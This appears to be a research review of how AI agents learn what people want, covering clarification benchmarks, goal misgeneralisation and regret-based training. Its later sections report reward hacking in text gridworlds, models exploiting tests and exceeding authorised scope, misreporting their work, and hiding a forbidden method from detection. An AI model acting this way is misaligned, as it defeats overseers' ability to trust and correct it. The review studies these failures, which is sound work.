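In AM-Bench, agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions. The averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. The harness appears to affect asking rates more than the model does, but almost entirely because of NullClaw. Without NullClaw, the rates vary about three times as much between models as between harnesses.

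The harness's effect on how often a model asks also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (11%) than in OpenClaw (19%). Similarly, in ClarEval, two coding tools running GPT-5 recovered different shares of the missing technical requirements, 75% for Codex and 40% for Aider. A rate of asking therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a designer who changes either would have to measure it again.

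Greater ability did not solve the problem in AM-Bench. The two GPT-5.6 models succeeded most often with complete instructions and least often, on average, with incomplete ones. This ranking comes from runs in which nobody answered the agents' questions, but it stayed the same in the estimates that assume an answer.

Results for the strongest models are scarce. AM-Bench's newest models include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tests no Claude models. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, although it was available by the time they wrote their paper. *RealSWE* (2026) gives coding agents the sparse requests that real users write. It leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and warns that its findings may not hold for the strongest coding models. Newer models may ask better questions, but these studies cannot confirm that.

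### A vague request or a difficult task

An agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and it should ask for clarification only in the second case. If a user wants "a shirt", for example, the agent may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts or because she has not mentioned a colour. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent starts each step by rating how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If the incompleteness rating is at least 0.5, the agent has to ask, however confident it is in the action.

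Matsnev tested this with five models on online shopping and on household chores in a text-based simulation, after removing details from half of the tasks. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were justified) with recall (the share of the incomplete tasks it asked about). On the household tasks, the method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of a prompt asking for a single confidence rating, and 36% higher than that of a similar prompt that also showed the agent its earlier ratings.

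But these comparison methods set a low standard. When half of the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. The new method's average F1 was 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. It correctly decided whether to ask in about 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, so it did distinguish complete from incomplete requests there. On shopping it was right only about 49% of the time. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on just 11% of the incomplete shopping requests, perhaps because a request that doesn't specify a colour still looks ordinary. GLM-4.7 did much better on the same benchmark, with an F1 of 0.76.

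Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced GPT-5.1's recall on household tasks from 48% to 4%. Matsnev reports that average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence rating and 27.0% with the two numbers, and suggests that the extra assessment distracts the model from the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference that small could also be chance. The study tests only the decision to ask, because any request for clarification revealed the complete goal.

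### Training agents to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting was not enough, because models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first measures how much the user's reply raises the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer, which favours useful questions. The second rewards or penalises the decision to ask, based on a label for whether the request was ambiguous.

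Other training results suggest that models can get better at judging when to ask, so the low rates in AM-Bench may not last. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about real gaps without asking irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions in the IN3 benchmark. It correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, vague and complete.

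However, a designer can only train an agent this way if they know what was missing. Li, Wu and Meng use the correct answer and a label for each request, and Trinh and colleagues use a list of the gaps that annotators planted. Nobody has this information when the reward is unknown, so a designer would have to train the agent on invented people with known preferences and hope that real people resemble them.

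### From a missing detail to an unknown reward

In most of these tests, the missing detail is one fact about one task, and the designer knows what it is. Trinh and colleagues require every gap to have a single unambiguous answer, because they could not score the questions otherwise. Pu and colleagues exclude requests that have several valid interpretations. But instructions with several valid interpretations are the ones that leave a person's reward uncertain. "Make the tests pass", from the calendar example, is a complete request under either hypothesis about what the programmer wants.

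Pu and colleagues also exclude a type of failure that matters a great deal for rewards, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal without any sign of trouble. If the age range is removed from an instruction to find all users aged 18 to 34, for example, agents will reliably find all users. They fail the original check but do what the new instruction asks, so Pu and colleagues count the variant as a new task and remove it from the benchmark. This is sensible in a test of clarification, since nothing in the request suggests that an age range is missing. But Langosco and colleagues found the same type of failure in CoinRun.

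A correct answer to a question can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose an agent asks whether a report should include customers' names, and the user says no. She may want to keep customer data inside the company, or she may only want a shorter report. The agent can complete this report perfectly without knowing which is true, but the reason matters the following week, when she asks it to send a contractor an error log that contains names. A benchmark would not count this new instruction as having a gap, because she has specified what to send and to whom.

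High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an agent can identify a reward. They show that it can notice some kinds of missing information and obtain an answer, which it would need to do to learn a reward from ordinary work. Low scores are more informative, because an agent that rarely asks about a missing prohibition is unlikely to discover on its own that the user cares about privacy.

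Low scores on these tests are weaker evidence against the designed environments discussed earlier. In those environments, a separate program chooses the scenario and asks the person the question, so the agent doesn't have to notice the ambiguity itself.

Matsnev's measure also leaves out a useful response, because it counts only requests for clarification. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write research reports, separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. An agent that writes "I left out the names because the contractor is outside the company" has not asked anything, but it has stated a hypothesis about the reward to someone who can correct it. Matsnev's measure would treat this agent like one that never noticed the problem.

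A closer test of reward identification would follow one simulated user through a series of tasks. The designer would give the user a lasting preference, such as keeping customer data inside the company, and let the agent ask questions only during the first few tasks. The later tasks would come with ordinary instructions, and some would involve the same preference in a different setting, such as sharing a calendar or backing up a database. For comparison, a second simulated user would give the same answers at first but only want short reports. An agent that treats the two users identically in the later tasks has learned their answers without finding out what either wants. It should have asked an early question that would distinguish them.

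## Whether training on distinguishing scenarios instils the intended goal

Even if a designer knows exactly what a person wants and can score an agent's actions correctly, the agent can still learn the wrong goal in training, as happened in CoinRun. The natural remedy is to train on levels where the right and wrong goals require different actions.

Langosco and colleagues tried this by training agents that differed in how often the coin appeared at a random spot. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents run past it far less often, and higher percentages helped more. The layouts already varied from level to level, so varying them had not been enough.

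The object may also have to be moved a long way. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then let it appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, presumably because this still brought them close to the cheese.

### Why an average can hide a rare level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when the share of distinguishing levels in training is too small to instil the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy goal there and still lose more than some amount $C$ of true reward. In non-distinguishing levels, pursuing the proxy goal loses no true reward. In what they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ after deployment. The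 worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is near one.

Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 mazes in which reaching the cheese is worth 1, with the cheese in the corner in 999 mazes and somewhere else in the last. One agent always goes to the corner, and another always heads for the cheese but gets lost 1% of the time.

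| Agent | Return in each of the 999 mazes | Return in the last maze | Average return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.01 |

The agent with the wrong goal has the higher average, but it also has much higher regret, measured here against the true reward. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after deployment, that agent's average falls to 0.1, while the other agent's stays at 0.99.

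A perfect agent would average 1, so maximising the average exactly would still find the right goal. But real training stops short of the maximum, and the corner agent is only 0.001 short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is how far below the best average training may stop. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal in every level and loses more than $\beta C$ after deployment. The proof constructs such a policy, which loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so at most $\alpha$ on average. The theorem shows only that training may produce this policy, not that it will.

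Their alternative is to minimise the worst case. An adversary, which is another program, chooses the distribution $\Lambda$ of training levels $\theta$ that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent trains to reduce it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. As long as the agent goes to the corner, the adversary picks the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere, so the agent's average return on the adversary's levels is 0.

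A second theorem guarantees that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also achieves an average return after deployment within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. An agent that can see the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the minimum is zero and the trained policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary could have chosen the distribution of deployment levels, so the policy's expected regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not depend on the share $\alpha$.

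The designer also doesn't have to know the proxy goal, because the adversary searches for any level in which the agent does badly by the true reward, whatever wrong goal the agent has learned. When the aim was to infer the reward, a missing hypothesis could ruin the result.

The guarantee depends on several idealisations:

- Training has to reach a policy close to the minimum. If the adversary also falls short of the worst levels by $\delta$, the permitted loss grows to $\varepsilon+\delta$.
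- The adversary must be able to choose the kinds of level that the agent will meet after deployment.
- The reward has to be right in the distinguishing levels, and in practice it may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

### Tests with cheese, dishes and keys

The experiments use three games in which a mouse moves through randomly generated mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it usually sits on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode. In the third, the mouse earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. Ordinary levels of that game have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to hoard keys wastes time there.

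The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods and tested the agents on distinguishing levels:

- Domain randomisation draws levels at the given share and maximises average return.
- Prioritised level replay keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to the levels it keeps, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

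Domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to instil the intended goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. With fewer, the mouse still moved competently but went for the corner, the keys or the dish, depending on the game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked with less.

ACCEL did best when it had a program that calculated the highest possible return in each level. It then worked in all three games whenever the share of distinguishing levels was above zero. At the lowest share above zero, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing levels among the 1.6 million it drew in one of the cheese games, but ACCEL could keep such a level and fill its collection with variations on it. With a share of zero, it had no distinguishing level to copy, and it failed unless its edits could also move the cheese,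 which let it make distinguishing levels itself.

Training for longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for using regret-based methods. In the dish game, when 1 in 1,000 levels was distinguishing, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past 200 million steps. When the share was lower, it made less progress in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had made in 200 million. Each training step does take longer with regret-based methods, and their runs in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

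The share of distinguishing scenarios that an agent needs in training depends on which goal it finds easier to learn. In the dish game, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. The 2% figure for CoinRun and the 1% and 10% figures for these mazes are therefore specific to those games and networks, and are no reason to expect that 2% would be enough for a coding agent.

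Some failures remained even where the average score was good. The researchers tested individual agents trained on the corner game, each in 122 mazes with the same walls but the cheese in different places. Some agents reached the cheese in most places but missed it in others. Such an agent has learned something close to "get the cheese", and a handful of distinguishing levels might not reveal the difference.

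### When training never separates the goals

The theorem about averages also covers a share of zero, where domain randomisation never samples a distinguishing level. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general result for that case. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every condition used in training. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and an unintended one, and that under some condition not used in training, every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal does very badly by the intended one. Their Lemma 1 states that if the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, it could output one that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere.

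The conclusion follows almost directly from the condition. An agent whose goal is to move right is optimal in every ordinary CoinRun level, so a method that may produce any optimal agent may produce that one. More levels of the same kind would not change this, nor would a more accurate reward for those levels.

Like Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honesty, their lemma gives no probability for the bad outcome. Real training methods also favour some of the agents that fit over others, as the repeated dish position showed, and a designer might be able to exploit a preference for the intended goal. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out methods that use something besides behaviour, such as feedback based on what is happening inside the model.

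The lemma also doesn't imply that adding distinguishing scenarios will solve the problem. They break the tie between the goals they were built to separate, but other goals may remain tied. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to it. Training had varied the yellow line's position, which gave the agents no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered.

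Developers can also write some scenarios that they cannot score. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The goals "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the developers include that code in training, the engineer's labels for it will be wrong. Another of their theorems covers this case. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable by the training reward imitates the evaluator.

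A badly scored distinguishing scenario can be worse than none. In the calendar example, a reviewer who approves any change that makes the tests pass would reward an agent for a change that treats 1900 as a leap year. Training would then favour the wrong goal, whereas training without the scenario would leave open which goal the agent learns.

### Language models in text gridworlds

The maze and CoinRun experiments used small networks that started with no knowledge. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small tasks from 2017. In some tasks, the reward the agent observes is only a stand-in for a hidden score that measures what the designer wants, while in others the two are the same. The prompts showed the models the grid and the available actions but did not describe the aim.

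In Boat Race, the agent observes a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score includes the penalty either way. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, which makes several attempts from the same starting point (four in this study) and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The figures below are approximate, and the last row shows a larger model that they did not train.

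| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion (not fully trained) | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained | 24 | 48 |

Before training, the Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum on both measures, so training produced the gap. In Boat Race, the models learned to step on and off a single arrow tile without going round the track.

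Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. A language model is competent enough to find some reward at once, so it settles on that strategy before it has tried the safe one. They tried several remedies without success:

- giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts
- prompting the model to explore
- showing it its last ten moves instead of two
- adding a bonus for varied output, which had no effect at a low setting and made the model incoherent at a high one.

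However, the Boat Race figures suggest a simpler explanation. The larger model completed laps for an observed reward of 24, while the trained models earned 22 by stepping back and forth. If the episodes were equally long, the reward barely distinguished the two strategies, and a model that had explored both would have had little reason to prefer laps. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward favours the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. These are failures of the reward, so they don't show what happens when a language model trains on a correct one.

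Two other tasks come closer, because their reward and hidden score coincide. In one, where the position of the hazards changes, models of every size learned to do well. In the other, the agent has to cross an island without falling into the water, and models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Each step costs a point and drowning ends the episode, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one of three runs.

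The reward on the island favoured the intended behaviour, but the smaller models hardly ever produced that behaviour, so GRPO reinforced the least bad of their attempts. Distinguishing scenarios can fail in the same way. Suppose a model takes the intended action in 1% of its attempts. A group of four attempts will include that action about 4% of the time. If one training scenario in 1,000 is distinguishing, the model can learn the difference between the goals from only about one group in 25,000. Raising the share of distinguishing scenarios to 10% improves this to one group in 250. Starting with a few demonstrations of the intended action might help more.

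Unlike a CoinRun agent, a language model can also be given the goal in words. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training. That is a large gain, but the Thinking version scored more than twice as high with no stated goal.

The gridworlds study did not vary the share of distinguishing levels, so it has no figure comparable to CoinRun's 2%. A designer could measure one for coding agents by training them on tasks where correct code always passes the tests, mixed with tasks that contain a wrong test at shares of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10%. The designer would then test the agents on a different kind of conflict, such as a speed benchmark that rewards skipping part of the calculation. An agent that handled new wrong tests but not these other conflicts would have learned a rule about tests, which is narrower than the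 goal of writing correct code.

### Estimating regret when nobody knows the best result

Like the regret method for inferring rewards, this method needs a solver, which open-ended tasks lack. For the corner game, a program finds the shortest path to the cheese. For the key game, the solver checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. But as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) note in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the best policy for each level is generally unavailable, so most methods approximate regret.

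The general-purpose estimate of regret in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments is the agent's best return so far in a level minus its current average. This estimate can miss regret when the agent has never done well in a level. If a mouse has always gone to the corner in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, its best and current returns are both 0, so the estimate is 0 although the true regret is 1. The estimate rises only if the mouse reaches the cheese by chance. In the key game, high returns in distinguishing levels rarely happened by chance, and ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. By the same estimate, a coding agent that has never reported a wrong test would likewise appear to have nothing to learn from a scenario that contains one.

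Measuring regret instead as the distance from a perfect score, on the assumption that one is always possible, makes impossible tasks look the most valuable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an adversary that had the same flaw because it picked the levels with the lowest return. For most of the shares they tried in the corner game, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did not learn to solve even the ordinary levels.

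For language models, a comparison with a better-informed agent may work better. A designer who knows the intended goal could run the same model twice, once with the ordinary instruction and once with the goal spelled out, and score both runs with the true reward. If the informed version averages 0.8 and the ordinary version 0.1, the regret is at least 0.7, because the best possible policy averages at least 0.8. The designer can then tell that the scenario is worth training on without knowing the best possible score. But if both versions score 0.1, the regret could still be anything up to 0.9.

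This comparison works only if someone can score the results. Scripts can score much programming work. When a person or a language model has to judge a report, choosing the scenario with the highest estimated regret tends to select for the judge's errors. Suppose 1,000 scenarios have no regret, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.32, which is enough to hide a scenario whose true regret is 0.3.

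Even exact regret can mislead when the agent lacks information. Beukman and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the agent cannot see which arm holds the goal. The arm with the goal pays 1 and the other pays −1, so an agent that has to guess averages 0. An informed agent would get 1, so the guessing agent's regret stays at 1 however long it trains. Ordinary mazes in the same set pay 0.9, so an agent that hasn't learned to solve them has a regret of at most 0.9, and the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for such cases allows an extra loss, here 1 in the ordinary mazes. An agent can lose at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

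Beukman and colleagues' solution is to fix the agent's behaviour in the mazes the adversary has already used, minimise the worst regret in the remaining ones, and repeat. A vague request is like the T-shaped maze for a language-model agent that has nobody to ask for clarification. An adversary would keep choosing such requests, and the agent would learn little from them. If the agent could ask the user for the missing fact, it could learn to handle the same requests.

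A designer who has already built distinguishing scenarios can make them a fixed 10% of training instead of estimating regret. At that share, even domain randomisation worked in all three maze games. Regret would then be useful mainly for finding conflicts the designer had not thought of. Holding back some kinds of scenario for testing would still be wise, since an agent can do well on every conflict it has trained on and fail on kinds it has not seen.

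## Whether pretrained knowledge of people makes identification unnecessary

The small networks that ran past the coin began training with no information about coins or the people who collect them, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both. If asked what someone playing a platform game probably wants, it would rank "get the coin" above "go right" before seeing a single level. It can also interpret most requests from a few words. If designed environments exist to find out what a person wants, a language model seems to start with the knowledge that the maze learner is meant to gain from them.

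### What a prior saves

The saving can be put in bits. If the model gives the person's true intent a prior probability of $p$, the information still needed to single it out is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

A learner that starts with a million equally likely hypotheses needs about 20 bits to identify the true intent, as in the counting bound earlier. If the model already gives the true intent a probability of 1/1,000, it needs about 10 bits. If that probability is 1/2, it needs 1 bit, which one reliable yes-or-no answer can supply.

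Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a flight-booking game that shows how choices and words provide information about a user's reward. Each user has a hidden reward that weighs eight features of a flight, such as carrier and price, and each weight takes one of five values. That makes $5^8 = 390{,}625$ possible rewards, or 18.6 bits. Picking one flight out of three reveals at most 1.6 bits, so a learner that only watched choices would need at least 12 to identify the reward. Words can reveal more. A user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is also the most expensive one has indicated that the airline matters to her, but not how she feels about high prices. Lin and colleagues' method treats each request as both a way to pick out a flight and a description of the reward. Its accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than that of methods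 that treat requests only as descriptions of actions.

The researchers drew the weights at random, so knowing what people are like could not help, though it would with real travellers. A model that knew only that people prefer low prices and few stops could rule out three of the five values for each of those features, which would reduce the total to about 16 bits. Much of what remains concerns preferences that vary between travellers, such as the choice of airline.

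### Who holds the view

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 had already made it much easier to specify what people value. He is responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long described this as a hard part of building safe AI. He argues that people can access GPT-4's knowledge of human values by asking it whether an outcome is good or bad, and that its answers are nearly as reliable as an average person's. He concludes that a later model could serve as an adequate "human value function", but does not claim that GPT-4 cares about that function.

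A more recent essay, *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), argues that, as of 2026, we can convey to a computer both what our words mean and what we actually prefer. In its example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a language model correctly works out that it should send the child to the parents. The essay calls the problem tractable rather than solved, partly because people can still easily get around a model's values with deliberate tricks.

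Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* explains that a model has to learn how promises, accusations and excuses work in order to predict text that contains them. This gives the model what the essay calls a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as a reasonable answer. Later training then selects from this prior instead of building values from nothing. *Alignment By Default*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, gave AI only about a 10% chance of turning out aligned in this way, but added that this might still be more likely to work than many deliberate proposals, including versions of IRL.

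### How well models predict people

The best evidence for the view comes from everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), 555 Americans rated how appropriate 37 behaviours were in 15 situations, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each combination of behaviour and situation. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings were. Among three later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

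The comparison slightly favours the models, because they tried to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mostly an estimate of a shared norm. Either way, an assistant that predicts the average American's ratings better than other Americans do would make a good first guess about a stranger.

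Inferring what one speaker means can be harder. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading vision-language models the Director Task, in which a speaker asks for an object but cannot see everything the listener sees. Without written reasoning, the models ignored the speaker's point of view on 78% of trials, much as children do. Reasoning helped several of them considerably. Part of the difficulty may be interpreting the pictures, but agents face the same problem in text. An agent that has searched a whole folder knows about files the user has never opened. When she asks for "the latest draft", she probably means the latest one she knows about.

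### Knowing an intent and pursuing it

A model that understands "get the coin" could still learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agents did. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI says in reply to Barnett that he never doubted a very capable AI could predict what people approve of, and that the hard part is shaping what it prefers. Another critic in the discussion objects to the bit count. A program that calls GPT-4 and asks what is good takes very few bits to write, but so does a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up. The count covers the information needed to pick out an intent but leaves out what is needed to make an agent act on it.

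Defenders reply that a phone call is a poor comparison, because the person who answers lacks the context, whereas in a language-model agent the same network holds the knowledge and makes the plan. They also argue that indifference is a less natural explanation of good behaviour. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, accepts that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well. Some experimental evidence links what a model reads to what it does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers added more positive material about AI systems late in pretraining, and the models behaved better even after further training on over four million examples of assistant conversations.

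Cases from 2026 show that the link is weak. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in software tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 11 hours when it counted such runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September OpenAI shelved a model that had gone beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and had sometimes misreported what it had done.

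These cases fit a description by Vojta Kovarik, who also took part in the discussion of Barnett's essay. He thinks that current models do care about people's preferences, but that it is hard to make them care robustly, which includes not also caring about other things. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the shelved model was better at finishing tasks that earlier models gave up on, and OpenAI found it hard to balance this persistence against staying in scope. If training rewards finishing tasks, a model can learn to finish them even when that means breaking a limit it understands.

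Cosmos Institute sees such behaviour as human corner-cutting, like that of overworked and poorly supervised employees. That may be right, but it weakens the case for relying on the prior, because a model trained on text written by people learns how they cheat as well as what they want.

### Misread, or read and disregarded?

Learning more about what a person wants can correct an agent's bad behaviour only if the agent had misunderstood that person. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed 122 evaluation runs and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, in which agents had acted outside the permitted scope. One cannot tell from the total alone whether the agents had misunderstood the limits or had understood them and exceeded them anyway.

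A designer would learn more by combining two checks. After an agent takes a questionable action, the designer can give a separate copy of the model the files and messages the agent had just before acting, and ask whether the person would approve of the action. The designer can also rerun the task with the person's intent spelled out.

| | Stops once the intent is stated | Continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
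| Copy predicts she would object | Treated an unstated wish as optional | Disregarded the intent |
| Copy predicts she would approve | Misread the intent | Did not understand the statement, or did not accept it |

DeepSeek R1's low arithmetic scores, discussed earlier, probably belong in the bottom left cell, because R1 seems to have misread the instruction and rarely scored low once the researchers clarified it. The case of the AM-Bench agent that read the root credentials also belongs in the left column, because the agent did not touch them when the instruction stated the rules. But nobody asked a copy of the agent whether the user would mind, so this case could belong in either row.

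The top left cell counts against the claim that identification corrects only misreadings. The model in that cell has nothing to learn about the person, yet writing her wish into the instruction fixes its behaviour. Designed scenarios can still help by showing her which wishes she needs to state.

GPT-6 Astra provides evidence for the top right cell. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it was harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In some tests it kept attacking simulated targets after the instructions had said that anything not listed was off limits. AISI notes that awareness of the simulation may have influenced the model. An agent that believes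 it is in a simulation could wrongly conclude that the testers don't mind, and its actions would then come from misreading their intent.

Both checks have weaknesses. Asking "would she approve?" draws attention to the action, so the copy may notice a problem that the acting model never considered. Mixing in questions about harmless actions would reduce this effect. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. Concealment is harder to explain as a misreading of what the user wants, because an agent has little reason to hide something it expects the user to approve of. Cosmos Institute cites Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model, which in rare cases reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. An inaccurate report alone is weaker evidence, because it can be an honest mistake.

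### People who differ from the average

Even an agent that faithfully pursues what it believes the user wants can fail if the user is unusual. Suppose a language model gives "get the coin" a probability of 98%, and "go right" and "go to the wall" 1% each. This player enjoys running to the end of the level, and she follows her goal nine times in ten. With equal priors, seeing her run past one coin on a ledge cut the probability of "get the coin" to about 5%. With the language model's prior, it falls only to 84%, then to 38% after a second run and 6% after a third. The strong prior saves time with most players, but with this one the agent needs two extra levels to reach about the same probability.

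That tradeoff is acceptable if the prior reflects how common such players are, but models often get this wrong. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their actual size. They were also poor at telling which societies found a behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

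Prompting in local languages helped only modestly. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. If a user says nothing about herself, an assistant may therefore treat her according to the model's idea of an American.

Describing the user does not necessarily fix this. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested a language model on data from American opinion surveys. Replacing the respondent's entire demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the change was not reliably towards the group's real views. In *SimBench* (2025), asking models to simulate a particular group lowered their scores by 9.91 points for groups defined by religious practice and by 1.24 for groups defined by gender. This test used the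 questions on which groups differ most, so the loss would usually be smaller. Individuals are even harder to simulate, and *SocioBench* (2025) reports that models generally predicted a person's survey answers correctly only 30–40% of the time.

A confident prior can be worse than none. Suppose 70% of users want an assistant to archive their old newsletters and 30% want it to delete them, but the model gives these intents probabilities of 97% and 3%. Averaged over users, the information needed to single out the right intent is

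$$0.7\log_2\frac{1}{0.97} + 0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.03} \approx 1.55 \text{ bits}$$

With accurate probabilities it would be 0.88 bits, and an assistant that knew nothing and gave each option 50% would need 1.

A user can tell the model about preferences that she knows are unusual, and a model that reads her messages may soon know more about her than any survey could provide. This works less well for preferences that she assumes everyone shares, because neither she nor the assistant has a reason to bring them up. What she says can also be ambiguous. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who says she enjoys articles about tennis, which could mean professional tournaments or advice on her own serve. They chose their three test domains because no amount of pretraining could supply a single correct answer in them.

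### Situations that no text describes

Human writing contains much more advice about what a colleague may do with a borrowed key than about what one of a thousand copies of an agent may do with a password that another copy has found. This situation is no longer far-fetched, since Eastern Eye mentions an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents took part in targeting the company Hugging Face. Yudkowsky argues that the values we would most want in a very powerful AI, such as having little impact or accepting correction, are not part of everyday human life and so are missing from the training text.

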